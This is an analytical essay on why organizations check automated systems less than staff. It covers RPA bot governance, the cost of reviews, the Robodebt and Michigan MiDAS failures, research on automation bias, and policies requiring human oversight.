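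The benefits system KY reduced payments automatically, so a file that a caseworker forgot could lead to a cut, whereas it would have left the payment unchanged if caseworkers had to make each cut by hand. The accounting firm BDO examined 20 municipalities and found wrongful reductions in 11 of them and in 16 percent of cases, according to DKNyt's *Nyt it-system trækker ulovligt borgere i kontanthjælp*. BDO wrote that in too many cases the system had cut a payment without anyone considering the decision, and it advised switching off the automatic reduction.

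The people who noticed the errors were often outside the software team. A resident of Dragør received repeated notices of a benefit reduction, and the municipality of Randers investigated why payments had fallen for people its caseworkers had reported as exempt. The ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand, opened an inquiry after media reports. In *Borgere blev trukket i kontanthjælp på grund af mangler ved it-system* (2023), the ombudsman called the number of people affected worrying and said the errors raised serious questions about whether the system had gone live too early.

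Both cases became public in a country where an outside official can investigate such errors, and both affected people who had a personal reason to check the result. An invoice bot that pays a supplier twice may lead only to a correction in the next month's accounts, and companies rarely publish such corrections. In the log, an attended bot's error may also look like its custodian's. The title of TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), on bots at the US tax agency, suggests that auditors have also often asked about other matters.

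Misuse of a bot's login is even harder to document. The intruders at Okta used a service account, but it did not belong to an RPA bot. The record would probably be about this thin whether bots were very reliable or nobody was checking them, so it is little help in judging how often they go wrong.

### Giving bots a sponsor and a surname

The US government has tried to bring bots under the rules it applies to staff. *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2019), memo M-19-17 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, explicitly covers robotic process automation tools and AI. It requires agencies to make the identity of each "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and to be able to issue, update, revoke and destroy its credentials.

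The memo still covers people in much more detail. It requires agencies to develop the means for "continuous vetting and evaluation of fitness" of personnel, and it specifies when a person's access must end, such as when an employee leaves or loses a credential. For bots, it requires a way to revoke access but doesn't specify when agencies should do so.

Agencies then struggled to apply their staff procedures to software. "We found that a lot of agencies were using human-based identity processes", a GSA official said in ExecutiveGov's *GSA Looks to Release Handbook on RPA Monitoring, Access Mgmt*. The handbook became the Federal CISO Council and GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), which gives examples. Identity forms had a field for the worker's desk location but none for the person in charge of a bot. Some agencies could not give bots individual user accounts, or did not allow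 it, and ran them on service or group accounts, which made them harder to tell apart from other software.

The playbook defines a digital worker as software that does a business task much as a person would and uses AI "or other autonomous decision-making capabilities". GSA officials presented the playbook as guidance for RPA, but a bot that follows fixed rules may not meet the second part of that definition.

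Under the playbook, an agency first scores the harm a digital worker could do. If the score is high enough, the agency assigns two people to the digital worker. The sponsor, a federal employee, is responsible for its compliance. The custodian runs it day to day, changes its passwords and monitors the data going in and out. The agency then creates an identity record, with the team's name as the first name and "DW" plus a number as the surname. The playbook's example is a hospital tool called "Diagnosis DW01".

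Sponsors and custodians have to recertify every year, or every six months for digital workers in the most dangerous category. The playbook describes recertification as a review of whether access is still necessary, but in its checklists the sponsor and custodian renew their acknowledgment of responsibility. A sponsor could satisfy the checklist by signing again without checking what the bot can open or what it did last year. None of the playbook's three steps covers retiring a digital worker, the stage neglected in GSA's own program.

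The scoring also leaves a lot to judgment. Suppose a federal agency scores the invoice bot. The bot gets 10 points for running unattended, 5 for using a modest amount of the agency's operational data, 5 for having access only to the internal network, and 10 for signing in through a standard account. It gets no points for acting on its own insights because it doesn't produce any, so its subtotal is 30. If the assessor decides that the bot's output affects only internal operations, it gets 5 more points, for a total of 35, the highest score that still counts as low impact. The agency then does not have to give it an identity, a sponsor or a custodian. If the assessor decides that paying suppliers affects outside organizations, the bot gets 25 points instead of 5, and the total of 55 would require a sponsor, a custodian and annual recertification. None of the six scoring factors measures how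 much money the bot can pay out.

Agencies are free to ignore the playbook, which states that it is neither official policy nor a mandated action. GSA's policy office helped write the first version, dated January 2021. Nearly two years later, other GSA offices were running 119 bots without the annual reviews that GSA's binding policy still required.

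## What checking costs and saves when work is automated

GSA's staff called weekly reviews of 119 bots unrealistic, and on cost grounds they may have been right. A company that watches a bot as closely as it watches a clerk can spend more on checking than it is ever likely to lose through the bot. But on plausible figures the sensible amount of checking is small but above zero, and an organization that starts cutting checks has little reason to stop at that amount.

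### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the review catches the error, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and c is the cost of the review.

If the invoice clerk handles 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong, at a cost of $50 each, errors cost $5,000 a month. If a second person can review an invoice for $1 and catches 80 percent of the errors, reviewing every invoice costs $10,000 and saves $4,000. At these rates, review is worth its cost only on invoices where a mistake would cost more than $125, which helps explain why companies want a second signature on large payments but not on small ones.

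The bot makes no random mistakes, but suppose that each month it has a 0.1 percent chance of developing a fault that corrupts 20 percent of its invoices, perhaps because a supplier has changed how it bills. The fault would cost $100,000 that month, so the expected monthly loss is $100. Checking 30 randomly chosen invoices before the company pays the batch costs $30. If the fault is present, the check misses it only if all 30 invoices are correct, which has a probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

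| Illustrative policy | Monthly cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, no review | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Clerk, every invoice | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Bot, no review | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Bot, sample of 14 | $14 | $4.40 | $18.40 |
| Bot, sample of 30 | $30 | $0.12 | $30.12 |
| Bot, every invoice | $10,000 | about $0 | about $10,000 |

The rows for the bot are based on the assumption that a reviewer always recognizes a corrupted invoice. If the reviewer recognized only 80 percent of them, the rate used for the clerk, a reviewer who checked 30 invoices would still find the fault 99.5 percent of the time. The cheapest policy in the table is to check 14 invoices out of 10,000.

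A few checks are enough because the bot's errors share a cause, and a repair also protects every later run. If a fault would otherwise go unnoticed until the end of the year, the expected loss over twelve months is about $7,800, while checking twelve samples of 30 costs $360.

Checking staff also deters misconduct, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose the clerk could divert $500 to a friend, but would lose a job worth $60,000 if caught. If the supervisor checks one invoice in fifty and spots 80 percent of diversions, the expected penalty is $960, so the theft isn't worth the risk. Those 200 checks cost $200 and protect all 10,000 payments, including the 9,800 nobody looked at. They also give the clerk a reason to be careful.

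Checking software with fixed behavior deters nobody, except perhaps a person who could tamper with it. A company that replaces its clerk with a bot therefore has good reason to drop the checks it made for deterrence, and checking 14 invoices a month instead of 200 would not be a sign of negligence.

The case is weaker for small faults and for enormous ones. A random sample of 30 invoices will miss a fault that corrupts only 1 percent of them about three times in four, and the fault could continue for years. An enormous fault may ruin a company before it can benefit from the repair, as nearly happened to the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

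### Why light checking turns into none

First, organizations count the benefits of automation in a way that discourages checking. GSA and HUD both reported the value of their bots in hours of work saved, and every hour spent on checking reduces that figure. The sample costs only $30, but someone who understands invoices has to check it, and that person may be the clerk whose job the company has just cut.

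Review also looks wasteful until something fails. If a bot has a 0.1 percent chance of a fault each month, the first fault takes an average of 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to appear. A manager who cancels the sample has a 94 percent chance of seeing no fault in the next five years. Real bots may well fail more often than this hypothetical one, but a manager who expects to change jobs in two years still has little to gain from paying for the check.

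L should include all the harm an error does, but an organization tends to count only its own share. If the bot's errors mostly shortchange suppliers, and the company bears less than $2.50 of each $50 loss, checking even the first sampled invoice costs the company more than it saves. A government agency that overstates what people owe it may have even less incentive to check, because its errors show up as money recovered and a review that catches them makes its results look worse.

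Two public systems made errors of that kind, and official inquiries and courts have examined both in detail. Both systems are well known because they failed, so they are better evidence of how checks disappear than of how often this happens.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2004, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that this comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department investigated the riskiest 20,000 because it couldn't afford to investigate the rest.

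In those 20,000 cases, a compliance officer contacted the person if necessary and asked for payslips. If the payslips didn't settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread annual earnings evenly over the period only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

They had good reason to treat averaging as a last resort. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and correctly declares no income. Averaging the earnings over 26 fortnights makes it look as if the student earned A$1,000 in each, and so hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

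The idea for Robodebt came from the backlog. In a November 2014 email reproduced in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official wrote that the latest year had produced discrepancies for 260,000 people, while the department could review about 30,000. The official proposed an automated debt calculation "without verification from employers". A colleague replied that this would probably save close to A$1 billion over four years.

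The department cut c in the formula by leaving out the work that established whether a person owed anything. Another planning document, from December 2014, recorded that averaging increased debts by 13 percent. On that estimate, restoring the check would have reduced the expected savings by adding staff costs and shrinking the debts.

The rule changed before the software was introduced. From July 2015, officers applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies and stopped asking employers for records. But Glenn notes that everyone who responded at that stage still spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation. The online system, which the department rolled out fully in September 2016, was meant to remove most of that contact. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview chapter from the later royal commission into the scheme, states that staff deliberately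 left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. If a person didn't reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

The department went from investigating about 20,000 cases a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. It planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

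When the department tested the approach in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted it after getting the first letter. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's conclusion that about 60 percent of the planned interventions could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. But the people running the scheme judged it by reviews completed and money saved, and on those measures it was doing well. A whistle-blower reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

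For five years, the government did not act on warnings about income averaging. In November 2014, policy staff at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law and that they couldn't see how such debts could be defended in court. An in-house lawyer raised a similar concern in December. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. From late 2016, newspapers, welfare groups and the department's own staff reported wrong debts, and tribunal members overturned some of them. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that this use of averaging was not permitted, but nobody had the advice finalized. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that such figures could not prove a debt.

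Glenn's investigation is the main evidence on the other side. In April 2017 he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. He also pointed out that about 20 percent of cases ended with no debt, much as under the manual process, but this doesn't show whether the debts the system did raise were the right size. In his own report, one woman's debt fell from A$4,386 to A$508 after staff reassessed it by hand. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled his office during the investigation, so his conclusion on accuracy deserves little weight.

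The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the scheme instead cost the government A$565 million.

Robodebt closely fits the account in which an organization books the savings and outsiders bear the losses. The software averaged people's incomes by default, which officers could do only after trying everything else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from such measures and give the finance department enough detail to test them. But a shortage of checks does not explain why the scheme lasted the full five years, because officials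 had plenty of evidence that the method was wrong, and some of them concealed it. Managers had already ignored a pilot, so a monthly sample would have been of little use to them. In the formula, d therefore has to cover both the chance that somebody finds an error and the chance that somebody acts on it.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusations were more serious. Its system, MiDAS, was designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists raising revenue among MiDAS's aims.

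MiDAS, too, averaged income. It spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, even when the worker had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in an early opinion on the system. If the result conflicted with the worker's claim, MiDAS sent a questionnaire.

The court's later *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the remaining steps. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the agency's rules treated them as having deliberately committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even when the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program could not determine what anyone had intended. It then issued the notices, added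 penalties of two to four times the overpayment, and after 30 days without an appeal began collecting the money, if necessary from tax refunds and wages. One claimant accused of wrongly receiving $7,095 got a bill for $34,475.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended. The plan still favored the computer, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with it. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, even though that reluctance was an informal check.

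The agency switched off fully automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after almost two years. A state review then found that 93 percent of them had been wrong, Associated Press (2017) reported. The reviewers had examined 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud cases. At that error rate, a random sample of three automatic decisions would have had a better than 99.9 percent chance of including a wrong one. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* attributes part of the problem to a fault in importing data, which often left MiDAS without all the information it needed. Checking a small sample would have been a good way to find that sort of fault.

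The 93 percent applies only to decisions that MiDAS made on its own. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases, which the agency reviewed in 2017. It had reversed 47.5 percent of the first 14,454 cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that human involvement halved the error rate. Staff also worked from the same decision rules as the software. In 72 percent of the reversals the problem was averaged wages, and a person applying that rule would make the same error as a program. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow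 to cooperate. An error rate near 50 percent would still justify a review wherever a false accusation does more than a few times as much harm as the review costs.

At first, little of that harm cost the agency money. It owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, often because it had not yet collected anything, and it had paid back $722,093, or about $105 for each reversed decision. After claimants had waited nearly nine years, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Michigan has also passed a law that prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

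The invoice bot worked until something changed, but Robodebt and MiDAS had a bad rule from the first day. Their missing checks are harder to excuse because a test against payroll records before release would have exposed the averaging problem without monthly samples.

### How the sum changes for AI agents

Neither inquiry dealt with AI agents, so this part is inference from the formula, again with invented figures.

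The argument for checking so few of the bot's invoices depends on its errors sharing a cause and on repairs lasting. Suppose an AI agent takes over the 10,000 invoices and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong in unrelated ways, such as misreading a handwritten total on one and matching another to the wrong order. Its errors cost $2,500 a month, half as much as the clerk's. A sample of 30 invoices has only a 14 percent chance of including at least one error. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the company would have to check about 600 invoices, for $600.

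Whether those 600 checks are worthwhile depends mostly on how many later errors the corrections prevent. If correcting the agent's instructions prevents a tenth of its later errors, the company saves $250 a month and recovers the $600 within three months. If the correction helps only with the invoice that prompted it, the company never recovers the money. A new version of the underlying model could also undo an old correction or introduce a new kind of error, so the company would have to keep testing.

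Ordinary deterrence doesn't solve this either, because an agent has no job or wages to lose. An agent could therefore make mistakes as varied as a clerk's at the volume of a bot, and neither of the cheap remedies would work well on it.

Having people review every invoice would cost $10,000 and save only $2,000. The company could instead have them review only the invoices where an error would cost more than $250, the point at which a $1 review breaks even at this error rate. It could also have a second program check every invoice. At one cent each, a program that caught half the errors would cost $100 a month and save $1,250. This works only if the two programs make different mistakes. If both misread the same handwritten totals, d is close to zero for those invoices, and the second check saves almost nothing on them.

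## Why people who monitor automation miss its errors

The invoice calculations assumed that a reviewer who looks at a wrong payment recognizes the error 80 percent of the time. That rate is optimistic when the work comes from a machine that is usually right. In one of the founding experiments on the subject, students followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions a computer gave them, even though accurate instruments on the same screen showed the right answer. If a reviewer of the AI agent's invoices also missed 65 percent of the errors, a $1 review would pay for itself only where an error would cost more than about $570, instead of $250.

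Poor monitoring does not by itself explain why an organization would check software less closely than staff, because people may be just as bad at catching a colleague's rare mistakes. To test this, an experiment has to give people the same advice from a machine and from a human. The classic studies instead compare people who have an automated aid with people who have none, or one kind of automation with another.

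### Two ways to get it wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. Suppose the invoice agent passes doubtful bills to a supervisor. If it fails to flag a bill that the company has already paid, and the supervisor lets the second payment through without checking the ledger, psychologists call this an error of omission. If it recommends paying for 50 chairs when the purchase order is for 40, and the supervisor approves, this is an error of commission, because the supervisor acted on wrong advice.

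Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A complacent supervisor has stopped looking, which may go unnoticed for years if nothing goes wrong. Complacency naturally leads to errors of omission, but the cause of the mistake over the chairs is harder to tell from outside. The supervisor may never have opened the purchase order, or may have read it and believed the agent anyway. Putting the order on the same screen as the bill would help in the first case but do little in the second.

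### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of why monitoring fails, predates most of the experiments and is mainly about operators in industrial process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

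Monitoring automation is hard because faults are rare. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes try to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The yearly sign-off in the federal playbook for digital workers has the same weakness, because a person can sign without paying attention to what they are approving.

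Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. When the machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal after a long period with little practice. Bainbridge worried that the plants of her day were relying on what former manual operators remembered, and that the next generation would lack that experience. The same could happen in accounts payable. A clerk who becomes the bot's reviewer knows which suppliers tend to send the same bill twice, but the clerk's successor may never learn this.

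Some recent evidence for this comes from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, cites a study of clinicians who received AI support for detecting tumours. Three months later, they were 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. Bengio and colleagues caution that research on such effects is at an early stage.

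Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person, and on more information, then no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this job "an impossible task". The problem is less severe for invoices than for a plant that changes by the second, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on one invoice, though not on each of 10,000.

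She also noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Current AI often fails in ways that are hard to notice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that its errors tend to be plausible but false outputs.

In her paper, Bainbridge argues from experience and other people's studies, and one of her own examples is evidence against the idea that operators trust automation too much. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

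### Steady automation and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss faults. In two experiments, forty people each flew a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on course and manage its fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions and detected only some of them. The share it detected stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

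After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with steady reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the steady routines were always poor and others were always good, so predictability seems to matter as well as quality. But learned trust alone does not produce the effect. When people had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

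Most reviewers have other work, as GSA's bot custodians did, so a test in which someone only checks a bot will probably make the check look better than it is in daily use.

The experiment compares one kind of automation with another, so it does not directly show that people watch machines less closely than colleagues, but it suggests how a difference could arise. A supervisor who has noticed that a clerk has good and bad weeks has a reason to keep checking, while a bot that has run without incident since 2021 provides no such reminders. This explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test. If it is right, people would scrutinize software less even without holding any particular belief about machines.

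### People with and without an automated aid

The 65 percent figure comes from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, and which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button when the plane passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

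Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, which partly explains the unaided students' nearly perfect score. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

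They did this even though they underrated the aid. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. Low stated trust apparently does little to keep people from missing errors, so doubts that employees express about AI in a survey are weak evidence that they check it carefully.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. On these figures, the aid is worth having unless an error on one of those 12 does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The harm could easily exceed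 that ratio when a company pays a fraudulent bill because its agent did not flag it.

Skitka then asked why people follow wrong instructions. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer indicated a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They learned how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to turn off. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Another 69 students, given a story about a car, showed the same overall pattern.

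Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator followed bad instructions because they did not check the gauges, and that they would not have dismissed the readings if they had checked. That seems likely, although students who only have to compare two percentages have an easier task than someone operating a joystick. Bengio and colleagues describe a more recent experiment that points to the same weakness. In it, 2,784 people had to correct an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task, and they were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. People with more favorable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

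These studies are strong evidence that people miss errors in an automated setting, but none of them included a condition in which a human colleague announced the events or made the suggestions.

### Machine advice and human advice

Experiments that include a human adviser have mostly found little difference in how readily people follow human and algorithmic advice. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert. A second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. The civil servants took part shortly after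 a national scandal over a biased algorithm, which may have made them unusually wary.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, and again it hardly mattered whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be agreement with a conclusion the person already found easy to believe.

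Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds, then gave them a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time with the AI and 6.1 percent with the analyst. The comparison group did so 12.1 and 11.1 percent of the time. Neither difference between the AI and the analyst was statistically significant.

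The cadets did respond to the adviser's record, as an organization would want. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The paper's summary statistics put overall switching at about twice these levels, so the gaps between conditions are a safer guide than the levels. In the full public survey of 9,000 people, from which the 702 came, the difference between AI and human advice was significant. People may therefore slightly prefer the machine's advice, and the smaller samples may have missed this.

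Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people generally relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) varied what people knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written answers to economic questions, and found that they did not systematically favor the human answers. Other researchers have documented algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better.

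Automation bias in the strict sense is therefore a weak explanation for why organizations check software less than staff. Merely telling people that advice comes from a machine seems to change their behavior very little. But these experiments deliberately give the human and the machine the same accuracy and the same short recommendation. In an office, a clerk hesitates over an odd bill and asks someone about it, whereas a bot processes it as fast as all the others. A 12-minute survey cannot show how a year of working with each would affect a supervisor's attention.

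### Which remedies work

Skitka's report also includes one of the more useful tests of remedies, in which 144 students used the same simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| Remedy | Unannounced events missed | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| A second person to help monitor | No significant change | No significant change |
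| The word "Verify" next to each instruction | No significant change | No significant change |
| Telling people that they must verify | No significant change | 3.31 of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training (not significant) |
| Teaching people about both kinds of error and how to avoid them | No significant change | 2.59 of six, against 3.84 |

Teaching people about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, but they still followed more than two in six. Nothing reduced the number of events they missed. This fits Bainbridge's view of vigilance. Knowing about the problem can remind someone to check an instruction that has just appeared, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts them to check.

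The result for pairs is troubling because a second approver is a common control. The second student had 75 multiplication problems to work on while monitoring, roughly like a manager who approves payments between meetings. A second signature cannot deter a bot, so with a bot it helps only if the manager notices a problem.

Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that imposing airline-style accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. By contrast, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or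 for the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft, so the extra demand added little. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithms and organizational responsibility, takes the optimistic view that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly.

This suggests that the wording of an invoice reviewer's job matters. A manager who counts completed approvals holds the reviewer accountable for speed, whereas in the experiments that found a benefit, people were accountable for making the right decision.

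Explanations are a popular remedy for AI errors, but they often fail to help people catch them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarizes several experiments on this. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better able to tell the two apart when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice. An agent that writes "the quantities match the purchase order" may therefore make a reviewer more likely to approve a wrong payment. Showing the two quantities side by side lets the reviewer check whether they match.

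A company could also test its reviewers. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which check whether employees depend too heavily on AI, but they stress that the usefulness of such measures varies greatly with the task and the people. For invoices, the company might add ten bills with known errors to a month's reviews and count how many the reviewer catches, replacing the assumed 80 percent with a measured figure. Bainbridge thinks it would be a mistake to make the system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

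She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. An accounts department could do this cheaply by having someone process its monthly sample of 30 invoices without seeing the bot's answers, and then compare the two sets of answers. The person would stay in practice and could not simply agree with the bot.

Checking a sample of 30 invoices can reveal a fault even if the reviewer is fairly poor. If a fault has corrupted 20 percent of the bot's invoices and the reviewer recognizes only 35 percent of the bad ones, the reviewer still has about an 89 percent chance of finding the fault. That figure assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which isn't true of a reviewer who never opens the purchase orders and so misses the same fault every time.

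### When a rule requires a human overseer

Governments have often responded to doubts about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that because the policies rely on this oversight anyway, agencies can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and point to the human overseer as a safeguard. On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none because it gives a false sense of security.

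*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct (someone exhausted lacks it), and the motivation to do the job properly. Most of the psychological experiments concern self-control, motivation and part of the knowledge condition. The students, for example, could already see the gauges and were free to ignore the aid.

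In the public systems that failed, the people monitoring them often lacked the knowledge or the power to correct errors. GSA's custodians had no access to the logs, and the examiners proposed for Michigan's fraud system could not have overruled the computer on their own. Training in automation bias would not have helped either group much.

Faas and colleagues also show that a rule requiring a human to review every decision can be impossible to follow in the time available. They ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They told participants that university regulations required a human overseer, and gave them 20 minutes to oversee the grading of 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred approaches such as learning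 where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and measured people's experiences more than the errors they caught.

Lumbroso similarly argues that if overseeing an AI agent only requires someone to approve or reject its output, a person who understands nothing about that output can meet the requirement, and that the permission prompts agents send their users can work this way. He proposes that each important decision come with a condition that would have changed it, so that a third party can test it. For example, an invoice agent might record that it would have withheld payment if the delivery note had shown fewer than 40 chairs. His examples come largely from his own projects, and he offers them as illustrations, so whether the proposal would improve real oversight is still unknown.

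Green would put the burden of proof on the organization. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public could then review that case. This demanding standard could block systems that would do better than the officials they replace, as the aided students did better overall than the unaided ones. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is also still useful. The harm comes when an organization treats that reviewer as if they caught nearly all of them and drops the tests and samples that would have found the rest.

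## Who is held responsible when software goes wrong

Green objected that agencies can point to a human overseer as proof that a faulty system is safe. When the system fails, the overseer is also the easiest person to blame, and blaming a person leaves less reason to ask what was wrong with the software.

That suggests scrutiny may also be light because people blame software less than they would blame an employee for the same error. Less blame would mean less pressure to investigate, and without an investigation nobody would write new rules or fund more checks. In the formula for when a review is worthwhile, blame raises L because it makes an organization bear losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders.

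The evidence is much better for the start of this chain than for the rest. Psychologists have often asked people whom they blame in hypothetical cases, but it is much harder to trace how that blame affects a company's budget a year later. The evidence for the later links is therefore mostly examples, above all the Post Office scandal in Britain.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

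Who is responsible if a fraudster emails the invoice agent new bank details for a real supplier and the agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account?

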